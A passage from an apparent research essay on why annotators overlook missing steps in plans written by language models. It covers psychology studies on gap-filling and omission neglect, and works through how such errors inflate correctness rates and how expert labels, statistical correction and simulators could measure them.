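| Three | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

After reading one story, students on average rated actions they had never read close to 4, the undecided midpoint of the scale. After two or three stories, they leaned towards thinking they had read them. They had little trouble rejecting the false actions, many of which paired an action with the wrong person or place.

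An annotator who knows how people get milk could likewise read the four-step plan and believe it included "open fridge". Annotators in the 2022 study each judged dozens of plans, so earlier plans that included opening a fridge might have made this mistake more likely.

The students' results may also apply to annotators, even though the students worked from memory, half an hour after reading in the second experiment, and annotators have the plan in front of them. An annotator who reads each step only once still has to remember the earlier ones, and people can fill in a gap within seconds.

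Strickland and Keil (2011), in *Event completion*, showed 58 adults videos of about 30 seconds of actions such as kicking a ball. Some videos left out the moment when the foot meets the ball, a cut of about a third of a second. One group then saw the ball fly away, a second saw something irrelevant, such as a person walking, and a third saw the video's segments in reverse order. All participants then looked at still pictures and said which had appeared in the video.

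When the ball's flight implied a kick that the video left out, viewers said they had seen the kick 74% of the time, compared with 51% and 47% in the other two groups. With a new set of videos, the figures were 55%, 28% and 27%. The groups did about equally well on the other pictures, so the flying ball had not simply made people more likely to say yes in general. Still, about half of the answers in the first experiment were wrong even when nothing implied the kick, and implying it added 23 percentage points.

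The best evidence that people don't overlook missing steps just through carelessness comes from Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*. They told 64 students that some football clips might be missing the moment when a player touches or releases the ball. In one version of the task, the students had to press a key as soon as they saw that moment. They still reported seeing it when it was missing, and did so more often when the next shot showed the ball in flight than when it showed something unrelated. When the moment was shown, they recognised it equally well in both cases.

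In a follow-up with 40 students, the researchers replaced the shot of the flying ball with a blank white screen, and the extra false reports disappeared. The students were evidently inferring the missing moment from what came next. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this, because an earlier experiment by the same group found the effect in elite referees and players as well as novices.

Readers may not need a familiar script to fill in a missing step. According to *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, people fill in missing moments equally often in familiar and unfamiliar settings. In the milk plan, the step "grab milk" might be enough to make a reader assume that the fridge is open, just as the flying ball made viewers assume a kick.

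If readers fill gaps by working backwards from later steps, they should overlook a missing "open fridge" more often than a missing final step. When a plan for "Go to sleep" stops at the bedside, for example, no later step implies that the person got into bed.

Scripts complicate this prediction. Bower and colleagues considered two accounts of what readers store. In the first, readers fill in the routine only up to the last action mentioned, so they would not add an ending. In the second, the routine's name weakly activates all of its actions, including the ending. They preferred the second account because it explains why reading about a dentist makes people misremember a visit to the doctor. In *Beyond the text*, Dewhurst, Holmes and colleagues had participants hear the same story under one of two titles, and the title affected which words they later falsely recognised as part of it. Annotators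 always see a plan under the name of its task, so they might supply a missing ending too.

Where the missing step falls may also matter. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people watched films and looked for cuts. They noticed more of the cuts between events as those cuts got longer, but few of the cuts in the middle of an event, however long. Opening the fridge falls in the middle of getting the milk, so we would expect people not to notice when a plan leaves it out.

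Readers may also fill in more missing steps when a plan is short. Bower and colleagues found that students falsely recognised an unstated action less often when the story gave two other actions from the same scene than when it gave only one. This result came from only a pilot study and was the opposite of what they had expected, but if it also holds for plans, readers would add more to GPT-2's short plans than to longer ones.

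Researchers could separate gap-filling from haste by giving annotators some plans that lack a predictable step, such as opening the fridge, and others that contain a wrong object, such as juice instead of milk. Hurried annotators should miss both faults, and extra time should help with both. Annotators who fill gaps should notice the wrong object but still miss the absent step. Steps in the wrong order would make a poorer comparison, because Bower and colleagues found that people tend to remember scrambled routines in their usual order.

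Extra time might reduce gap-filling, but it is uncertain by how much. Boger and Strickland (2025) describe such distortions as quick and automatic, which suggests that more time might not help much. However, a slow reader can go back and check the list, which none of the viewers could do with a video.

### Not considering what is absent

An annotator can also approve the milk plan without imagining that it includes "open fridge". All four of its steps are sensible, and the annotator may judge them without asking what else the task requires.

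The classic experiment on this used a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (*Facts vs. Fears*, 1980) showed students a tree for a car that won't start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed, and a group of professional mechanics also did the task. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

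If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved all the failures from the removed branches into "other". Let $o_{\text{full}}$ and $o_{\text{pruned}}$ be the shares that people gave to "other" with the full and the pruned tree, and let $r$ be the share that the full-tree group gave to the branches that were later removed. The fraction of missing failures that people moved is

$$m = \frac{o_{\text{pruned}} - o_{\text{full}}}{r}.$$

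| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other" if nobody forgot anything | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

When branches were missing, people roughly doubled or tripled the share of failures they assigned to "other", but that was still far too little. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems harsh, because on the same pruned tree the mechanics moved more than twice as large a fraction of the missing failures to "other" as the students did. However, only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the pruned one.

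Researchers disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. They found that the causes removed from the tree did not come to mind easily, and that people sometimes weren't sure which branch a cause belonged to. They found no sign that people underestimated the "other" category because they trusted the tree to be complete.

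*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes a rival explanation, that people start by dividing the total equally among the options they see and then adjust too little. "Other" would start at about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, so removing branches would raise it somewhat even if nobody thought about what was missing.

If that account is right, we can learn less about plans from the experiment than it first seems, because annotators who answer yes or no aren't dividing a total among options. The bias also shrank as people's knowledge of the subject increased, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

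Judging products is closer to rating plans, because people assess the whole from a list of its parts. Psychologists who study product judgements use the term "omission neglect" for the failure to allow for missing information. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) had 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about features such as its frame and riding comfort, and others about features such as its weight and warranty. The researchers then removed the description and asked which features matter most when judging any bicycle.

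On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that the other group had read about. The description they read had influenced their idea of what a good description should cover. The 18 students who knew most about bicycles showed no clear preference (2.22 against 1.78), though a preference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment with cameras. People with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated one just as highly, and just as confidently, after reading about a few good features as after reading about many. Their ratings became more cautious only when the researchers made them aware that important information was missing. In other studies, however, people gave more moderate judgements when they had less information.

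If annotators judge plans in the same way, the steps they read would shape their idea of what the task requires. Relevant knowledge should then help them notice a missing step more than extra reading time would. Someone who has programmed a household robot should notice the closed fridge even when reading quickly, while someone without that experience could read the plan slowly and not think of it.

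Thinking about the requirements first should help too. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that people overweighted the features they were shown less if they had considered their criteria beforehand, or if they could compare the product with another one described by different features. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) report in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* that people notice missing information more readily when they are thinking in concrete terms. Some annotators could list the steps they consider necessary before reading a plan, while others spend the same total time reading it twice. If the first group caught more omissions, haste would be a poor explanation for missed steps.

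Researchers could separate omission neglect from gap-filling by hiding the milk plan after annotators approve it and asking whether it included opening the fridge. Annotators who had filled the gap should tend to say yes, while those who had never considered the fridge should say no or be unsure. Many of this second group might then want to change their verdict.

The two explanations also predict opposite effects from showing annotators a fuller plan for a similar task. If annotators fill gaps from memory, an earlier plan that includes opening the fridge should make them more likely to think that the current one does too. If they fail to consider what is absent, a fuller plan beside the current one should make the missing step easier to spot. The result may depend on whether annotators see the plans one after another or side by side.

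### Accepting a new name for the task

A plan that only restates its task, such as "Go to bed" for "Go to sleep", is like a circular explanation, which explains something by repeating it in different words. Why people might accept such a plan is a separate question from why they overlook missing steps, and the evidence on it is more indirect.

Bower and colleagues describe routines in levels, much as hierarchical planning does, and point out that people can often answer a "how" question by moving down a level. Someone asked how they ordered at a restaurant might say that they called the waiter over and pointed at the menu. Restating the task, for example by saying that they ordered food, stays on the same level.

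Readers seem to move easily between levels of detail. In the recall experiment, a small number of recalled actions were neither in the story nor ordinary script actions, and 40% of these were summaries. For example, a student might replace filling a coffee pot and putting it on the stove with "She heated some water." To accept a plan that restates the task, a reader would have to move the other way, from a summary to its parts. This is plausible because the name of a routine can bring the whole routine to mind. But the students weren't judging whether a summary would work as instructions, and a person can know what "Go to bed" involves and still reject it as a plan.

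People may accept a plan that only restates the task because they can fill in the steps themselves. If so, they should accept more such plans for tasks they know well. Someone who has descaled a kettle many times might approve "Remove the limescale from the kettle" as a plan for "Descale the kettle", while someone who never has would realise that they still didn't know what to do. If haste were responsible, both should approve the plan about equally often, and both should reject it more often when given more time.

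Comparing paraphrases with exact repetitions would also help. Annotators who reject "Descale the kettle" as a plan for "Descale the kettle" but accept a paraphrase probably haven't recognised the rewording. Those who accept both may think the name of the task is enough instruction. The questionnaire's warning against restated tasks might help the first group once they knew what to look for, but the second group would disagree with it.

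### Trusting confident text

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the evidence closest to plan rating, because its crowd workers judged text from language models with the text in front of them. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. In one experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to make the responses more or less assertive, or more or less complex. Workers then marked whether each response contained particular kinds of error. The researchers also labelled 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates.

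Workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer cases of responses misrepresenting information from the prompt. This gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. Workers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Complex language had no such effect on the workers' estimates of factual errors, so confidence in particular seems to mislead people, rather than impressive writing in general.

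Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weaker because they wrote the reference labels themselves and knew what they expected to find. Factual errors are also hard to agree on. In an earlier round, chance-corrected agreement between workers was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals to answer.

That earlier round also included attention checks, in which one of the two responses had been written for a different prompt. Workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. This suggests that most of them were reading, but it doesn't rule out haste, because a glance is enough to see that a response is about the wrong subject. An annotator could pass every check and still read too quickly to notice that the fridge was closed.

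Workers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, and that this impression then affects how they judge each kind of error. An annotator who likes how a plan reads might therefore look less carefully for missing steps. The awkward wording of the human-written programs could have made annotators look more carefully.

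These results may not fully apply to missing steps. Hosking and colleagues asked about ten kinds of error, including repetition, irrelevance and bad formatting, but not omission. Plans also vary much less in tone than ordinary prose, since nearly every step is a command with no hedging, such as "Walk to fridge". If commands sound confident, annotators might trust all plans a little too much, but that wouldn't favour GPT-2 over any other model.

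A test could give two groups the same steps of the incomplete milk plan and change only the tone, so that one group reads "Grab the milk" and the other reads "You could probably grab the milk at this point". If tone affects judgements of plans, the second group should reject the plan more often. Hurried people may rely on tone as a shortcut, so some annotators in each group should have to answer quickly while others get plenty of time. Comparing them would show whether extra time removes the effect of tone. If it does, haste was part of the cause.

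## How much can overlooked omissions raise a correctness rate, and for which models?

The effect of overlooked missing steps on a model's correctness rate depends on three quantities, whatever causes annotators to overlook them. The first, $q$, is the share of the model's plans that are adequate, meaning they would work for a stated executor and starting state. The true acceptance rate, $t$, is how often annotators approve an adequate plan, and the false acceptance rate, $f$, is how often they approve an inadequate one.

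Approvals of adequate plans make up $q \times t$ of all verdicts, and approvals of inadequate plans make up $(1-q) \times f$. The measured correctness rate is their sum:

$$R = qt + (1-q)f.$$

Subtracting the true share gives the error in the score:

$$R - q = (1-q)f - q(1-t).$$

Annotators raise a model's score when they approve inadequate plans and lower it when they reject adequate ones. These mistakes therefore tend to raise the score of a weak model, which writes mostly inadequate plans, and lower the score of a very strong model, which writes mostly adequate ones.

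Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out where the two errors cancel. They study LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' output, but the arithmetic is the same for people. The score is correct when

$$q = \frac{f}{f + (1 - t)},$$

too high below that point and too low above it. Suppose annotators approve 95% of adequate plans and 20% of inadequate ones. The errors then cancel at $q = 0.20/0.25 = 0.80$.

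| True share of adequate plans | Measured correctness rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% | +17.5 points |
| 30% | 42.5% | +12.5 points |
| 50% | 57.5% | +7.5 points |
| 80% | 80% | None |
| 95% | 91.25% | −3.75 points |

The model with 80% adequate plans gets an accurate score, while the one with 10% appears almost three times as good as it is. The true gap of 70 points between them shrinks to 52.5. For any two models A and B that face the same $t$ and $f$,

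$$R_A - R_B = (t - f)(q_A - q_B),$$

so every gap shrinks by the same factor, here 0.75, but the better model stays ahead as long as $t$ is larger than $f$.

These rates are invented, but real graders can distort scores even more. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an LLM judge read other models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions and decided whether it led to the right answer. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered 33.4% of the law questions correctly, but the judge passed its reasoning on 72.3% of them.

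### When some models' faults are easier to miss

A single false acceptance rate for all models is a convenient assumption, but an unlikely one. The rate is an average over a model's inadequate plans, and those plans can fail in different ways. If a share $w_k$ of them have fault $k$, and annotators approve plans with that fault at a rate $f_k$, then

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

Some of GPT-2's inadequate plans, for example, copied the prompt's example, while others left out steps or restated the task. If the two groups were equally large and annotators approved 2% of the copies and 38% of the rest, $f$ would be 20%. For a model that never copied but otherwise failed in the same way, $f$ would be 38% with the same annotators.

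Differences like this can reverse a ranking. Let model A have 10% adequate plans and model B have 30%, with $t = 0.95$ for both. Model A writes short plans whose gaps are easy to miss, so $f = 0.35$. Model B makes obvious blunders, so $f = 0.10$. Then

$$R_A = 0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.35 = 0.41,$$
$$R_B = 0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.355.$$

Model A gets a higher correctness rate than model B, even though it produces only a third as many adequate plans. If B's rates stay fixed, A overtakes B once annotators approve more than about 29% of A's inadequate plans.

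Evidence from another field suggests that checkers may accept wrong answers more often when they come from strong models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models check each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One checker rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The weak model's solutions often contradicted themselves, while the strong model's tended to follow consistently from an early mistake.

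$f$ was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. If those rates are applied to the models with 10% and 80% adequate plans, respectively, and $t$ stays at 0.95, the weak model's score rises by about 28 points and the strong one's by about 13. The weak model still gains more because it has four and a half times as many inadequate plans.

It is unclear whether plans follow the same pattern. A checker can spot contradictions in the reasoning of a mathematics solution, but a plan such as "Go to bed" has none to spot. A weak model's plan could therefore be hard to fault because it contains so little detail.

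The true acceptance rate can differ between models too. Fiedler found that Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of biology questions and Qwen 2.5 7B on 71.8%, but two LLM judges scored Gemma 3 about 12 points lower than Qwen, mainly because they rejected far more of its correct reasoning. One judge approved 75% of Gemma 3's correct reasoning, compared with 99% of Qwen's. The awkward wording of VirtualHome's human-written programs may have had a similar effect.

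### Working back to the true share

If researchers know $t$ and $f$, they can solve the formula for the true share:

$$q = \frac{R - f}{t - f}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%.

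The same correction shows how sensitive GPT-2's score of 29.25% is to the false acceptance rate. With $t = 0.95$,

$$f = 0.10: \quad q = \frac{0.2925 - 0.10}{0.85} \approx 0.23, \qquad\qquad f = 0.20: \quad q = \frac{0.2925 - 0.20}{0.75} \approx 0.12.$$

Doubling $f$ roughly halves the share of plans that were really adequate. Neither result estimates GPT-2's ability, because the 2022 study did not measure $t$ or $f$.

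The published scores limit what $f$ could have been because, as Edwards and colleagues point out, some combinations of error rates are incompatible with a given result. A correctness rate is a weighted average of $t$ and $f$, so it must lie between them. If annotators approve adequate plans more often than inadequate ones, then $f$ for GPT-2 was at most 29.25%, apart from sampling error. Huang and colleagues also tested a smaller GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which scored 15.81%, so its $f$ was at most about 16%.

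So annotators rejected most of GPT-2's inadequate plans but may still have been poor at noticing omissions. If half of the larger model's plans were copies that nobody approved, the approval rate for its other inadequate plans could have been as high as 58%.

### Measuring how often annotators are wrong

The most direct way to measure $t$ and $f$ is to have experts label a sample of each model's plans as adequate or inadequate, then count how often ordinary annotators approve each kind. Both groups need the same description of who or what will carry out the plan and of the starting state.

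Researchers can also create inadequate plans by taking plans that work in a simulator from a fixed starting state, deleting one step from each, and running the shortened versions to confirm that they fail. Some annotators would see the full version of a plan and others the shortened one. Approvals of the full plans give $t$, and approvals of the shortened plans give $f$ for omissions. Researchers could also vary which step they delete, to compare a missing middle step with a missing final step.

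Earlier papers have tested annotators on items with known answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrects one person's judgements of image labels using that person's error rates on control images. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) mixed eight known fallacies into a set of arguments. Of three annotators, two caught seven and one caught six. Eight items are enough to identify an annotator who isn't reading, but too few to measure $f$, because one miss in eight is compatible with a true miss rate from under 1% to just over 50%.

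However, removed steps may not resemble a model's own omissions. A ten-step plan with one step deleted, for example, is very different from the plan "Go to bed". *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026), a theoretical paper on automated checking, argues that researchers should measure false acceptance on the errors a model actually makes, because a checker that catches artificial errors well can still be bad at catching real ones. A sensible compromise would be to measure $f_k$ for each kind of fault with constructed plans, and have experts sort a sample of each model's real plans to find the shares $w_k$.

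Lee and colleagues show that measuring $t$ and $f$ once and using them for every model works if verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. In that case, the labelled set doesn't need the same proportion of good answers as the set being corrected. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this in an experiment where the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points as the proportion varied from 30% to 70%.

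But the shortcut fails when judges miss errors or reject correct answers more often for some models than for others. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma 3 was actually almost 5 points ahead of Qwen, but the raw scores put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers put Gemma 3 even further behind, by 22 or 33 points depending on the judge.

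Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but left ranges too wide to be useful. Fiedler got better results from a method that starts with the average of the human-labelled answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. This method put the right model ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 5.

### How uncertain a corrected score is

A corrected score inherits the uncertainty in $R$, $t$ and $f$. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate formula for human raters. If researchers estimate $t$ from verdicts on $n_1$ adequate plans and $f$ from verdicts on $n_0$ inadequate ones, then

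$$\text{Var}(\hat q) \approx \frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\text{Var}(\hat R) + \frac{q^2\, t(1-t)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-q)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}\right].$$

If $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$ were each measured for GPT-2 on 100 plans of the relevant kind, and $R$ had its reported standard error of 5.28 points, the corrected score would be 12%, with a standard error of about 8.5 points. Its 95% confidence interval would run from below zero, which is impossible, to about 29%, so even 200 labelled plans would not be enough to show that the correction had improved on the raw score.

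Collecting those plans would also be slow. If only 12% of GPT-2's plans were adequate, experts would have to read roughly 800 to find 100 adequate ones. For a weak model, though, the formula requires far more inadequate plans than adequate ones. Choi and colleagues' rule for dividing a fixed number of labels gives a ratio of about 13 to 1 in this example. The rule requires $t$ and $f$, which nobody knows in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten examples of each kind.

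Having too few examples of inadequate plans can make a correction unreliable. The HIV estimate of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points, and about four-fifths of its variance comes from the validation study including only 32 uninfected people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which recommended films were checked against a catalogue. With only three labelled examples of films outside the catalogue, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

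The correction is also unreliable when $t - f$ is small, because it divides by that difference. The automated judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* caught only one of 14 wrong labels in one set of images, so $t - f$ was 0.06. Dividing by 0.06 multiplies any error in the raw rate by almost 17. If annotators approve restated tasks nearly as often as real plans, no formula can reliably recover how many of each a model wrote.

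For a study with 88 plans per method, it would be simpler to have experts label all 88, which would give $q$ directly. For a larger set, labelling a random sample is often more efficient than using the labels to correct other verdicts. By Choi and colleagues' formula, correction in the GPT-2 example would need more than twice as many expert labels as a direct estimate of the same precision, even with unlimited annotator verdicts. When Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of models and LLM judges on one set of questions, correction needed fewer human labels in only six.

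Measuring $t$ and $f$ would still be worthwhile for learning how far annotators can be trusted, and which faults they miss.

### Why more annotators may not help

A correctness rate averages all verdicts, so adding annotators reduces its random error but not the inflation from overlooked omissions. With the rates in the first example, a model with 10% adequate plans would score close to 27.5% whether 50 or 5,000 people judged its plans.

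Voting on each plan can do better, depending on how the mistakes are spread. Suppose annotators approve 30% of inadequate plans on average, and a plan passes if at least 70% of them approve it, the threshold that Huang and colleagues used for their stricter score. If each annotator has an independent 30% chance of approving any inadequate plan, the chance that at least seven of ten approve it is

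$$\sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.011.$$

Voting would catch almost every inadequate plan. But if all judges wrongly accept the same 30% of inadequate plans and reject the rest, voting would correct none of their mistakes. The table also includes an intermediate case.

| How annotators respond to inadequate plans | Inadequate plans that pass, 10 annotators | Inadequate plans that pass, 100 annotators |
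|---|---|---|
| Each plan has a 30% chance of fooling each annotator | 1% | Almost none |
| Half have a 60% chance, and half fool nobody | 19% | 1% |
| 30% fool everyone, and the rest fool nobody | 30% | 30% |

The average approval rate is 30% in every row, so the correctness rate can't be used to tell these cases apart. With enough annotators, voting removes flawed plans unless more than 70% of people wrongly approve them.

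Han analyses a stricter rule, under which every checker has to approve an answer. With an average false acceptance rate of 30%, five independent checkers would all approve about 0.24% of wrong answers. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.3, they would all approve about 4.9%, twenty times as many. The wrong answers that pass the first few checks are mostly the deceptive ones, so each further check rejects a smaller share of them.

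*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this kind of overlap in nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges decided how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and the majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. On one dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

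Nobody has measured how often annotators make the same mistakes about plans. Voting should help if they miss steps because they are tired or distracted, since those mistakes should be fairly independent. But if they mentally fill in the missing steps from a familiar routine, they are likely to overlook the same ones, because people largely agree on what a routine involves.

The standard errors in the 2022 study can't show how much overlooked omissions raise the correctness rate, because they measure how much annotators' overall approval rates differ. Suppose a model writes 88 plans, of which 9 are adequate and 15 omit a necessary step without any annotator noticing. If all ten annotators approve exactly those 24 plans, each approves 27% and the standard error across annotators is zero, even though only 10% of the plans are adequate.

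Counts of approvals for each plan would be more informative if experts had also labelled the plans. If the inadequate plans mostly received two, three or four approvals out of ten, the annotators' mistakes would look independent. A cluster of inadequate plans with nine or ten approvals would suggest that the annotators tend to miss the same problems, which adding more annotators of the same kind would not fix.

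## Do plans that people approve work when carried out?

Researchers can identify mistaken approvals by using expert labels or by carrying out the plans, which doesn't rely on anyone noticing a missing step. Huang and colleagues reported no such trial of the approvals they distrusted, but later researchers have compared people's verdicts on plans with simulator results, answers known in advance, a software agent's actions, and months of human work.

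### What an approval predicts

The share of adequate plans, $q$, and the true and false acceptance rates, $t$ and $f$, also determine the chance that an approved plan is adequate:

$$P(\text{adequate} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{qt}{qt + (1-q)f}.$$

With the invented rates used earlier, $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, 95% of approved plans are adequate if 80% of all the model's plans are. If only 10% of all its plans are adequate, the figure for approved plans falls to about 35%, even though the annotators are just as careful. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, the formula reduces to $q$, so an approved plan is no more likely to work than one picked at random.

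An approved plan's failure is evidence that the annotators misjudged the plan only if the plan caused the failure. If a robot follows the full milk plan but drops the glass, the annotators were not wrong to approve the plan.

### Showing people only the steps that ran

Raman and colleagues made human ratings of plans depend partly on whether the steps could be carried out. Their method, CAPE, tells a language model when a step has failed and asks it for a corrective one. They tested CAPE and several rival methods on 100 household tasks in seven VirtualHome homes. For half of the tasks, five crowd workers judged each plan, but saw it only up to the first step that the simulated agent could not carry out.

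Without "open fridge", the milk plan would have reached raters as a single step, "walk to fridge". They could see that this won't produce a glass of milk without noticing that a step was missing. But the cut doesn't expose omissions that violate no precondition, as when a plan for "Go to sleep" stops at the bedside.

| Method | Plans that ran to the end | Correctness rate | Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) |
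|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | 72.52% | 38.15% | 0.47 |
| SayCan, as Raman and colleagues rebuilt it | 100% | 28.89% | 0.33 |
| CAPE, highest-scoring version | 96.29% | 49.63% | 0.39 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

In the original study, the GPT-3 version of Huang and colleagues' method scored 66.13%, 28 points higher than the later score. Truncating the plans that failed to run to the end may explain some of the drop, but not all of it. These were about 27.5% of the plans, so cutting them could lower the score by at most 27.5 points, and only if annotators would have approved all of them whole and none of them cut. If annotators would have approved the whole plans at the average rate of 66%, losing all those approvals would lower the score by about 18 points.

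The other 10 points or so would have to come from other differences between the two studies, which used different tasks, different versions of GPT-3 and annotators from different crowdsourcing sites. The 18 points wouldn't measure overlooked omissions either, because a plan can stop for other reasons, such as naming an object that the home doesn't contain. To isolate the effect of truncation, Raman and colleagues would have had to show the same plans in full to a second group of annotators.

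Like the wandering agent's plan, SayCan's plans ran but often didn't accomplish the task. SayCan chooses each step by combining the language model's estimate of how likely the step is with an assessment of whether the robot can do it at that moment. In the version shown in the table, the assessment of what the robot could do was always right, so every plan ran to the end, yet 71% of the verdicts were rejections. Raman and colleagues explain that the method tends to keep choosing actions that are possible now, and never chooses the one that would make the rest of the task possible.

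The low score is for Raman and colleagues' reconstruction, which had to choose among more than 50,000 action-object pairs in VirtualHome and considered at most 1,500 at each step. For the original system, they cite a planning failure rate of at least 16%. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), that system's developers asked three people whether the plan could achieve the instruction, and separately asked three people who watched the robot whether it had. A plan or an attempt counted as successful if two of the three people said yes. With both verdicts for the same instruction, a reader can tell a bad plan from a good plan that the robot carried out badly.

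Raman and colleagues also compared the final state of each home with its state after a human-written program. Ranking their ten methods and variants by this match gives nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness rate, which came from annotators who saw only what the agent had done. The rank correlation is about 0.93. But most of the ten are variants of CAPE, and the match was between 94% and 97% for all of them, presumably because most objects in a home stay as they were whatever the agent does. Agreement between averages also doesn't show that the plans people approved were the ones that worked.

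A trial with Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, covered only six tasks in two settings, too few to show whether plans that people approve work when carried out. Spot carried out every plan from the best version of CAPE, and half of the verdicts on those plans were approvals. But people barely agreed (kappa 0.12) on whether the plans accomplished tasks such as "prepare for a run on a warm day".

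Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, evaluated plans without human judges. They executed plans from GPT-2 and similar models in VirtualHome as far as possible, then measured how closely the resulting changes to the home matched those made by a human-written program. In one example from the paper, a small model restated the task "work in office" as "Go to office" and then "work".

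The smallest GPT-2 wrote plans that averaged 1.04 steps and shared almost nothing with the human programs, yet it scored 33.4% on the final state of the home. Huang and colleagues' method, running on a larger GPT-2, scored 33.3%. It seems a model could score about a third while doing almost nothing, perhaps because some tasks leave the home unchanged. A simulator with a weak goal check can also give credit to a plan that only restates the task.

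### Robot puzzles with known answers

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a standard planning puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Each puzzle has a precise starting position and goal, so a plan is either right or wrong. Thirty people from a crowdsourcing site each judged eight plans, two from each of four planners, and earned a bonus for accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones.

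One planner was a conventional search program, whose plans were always right. The other three used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and half of their plans were right.

| Planner | When people gave their verdict | Correct verdicts out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | Before learning whether the plan worked | 1.76 |
| Language model | Before learning whether the plan worked | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanation | After reading what was wrong, if anything | 1.76 |
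| Language model with revision | After choosing where the model should start rewriting | 1.38 |

The second row allows a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate, which Huang and colleagues' study can't provide. With one right plan and one wrong plan per person, the average number of correct verdicts is

$$t + (1 - f) = 1.52, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = t - 0.52.$$

Both of the search program's plans were correct, so its row gives $t = 1.76/2 = 0.88$. If people accepted the language model's correct plans equally often, $f$ was about 0.36, so they accepted more than a third of the faulty plans. Even if they accepted every correct plan, $f$ could not have been above 0.48, apart from sampling error. With $t = 0.88$, $f = 0.36$ and half the plans adequate, about 71% of the approved plans would work.

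These people had a reason to be careful and knew both the starting state and the goal. They were also unlikely to assume that a robot moving balls according to fixed rules would fill in a missing step, so that assumption is a poor explanation for most of their errors.

The estimate doesn't transfer directly to the milk plan, though. The faulty plans included impossible moves as well as missing ones, and Chen and colleagues don't report acceptance rates for each kind. Moving balls between numbered rooms also isn't a familiar routine, so people can't fill in a missing step from memory as they might with a fridge. They are still likely to make mistakes, because they have to keep track of several balls at once.

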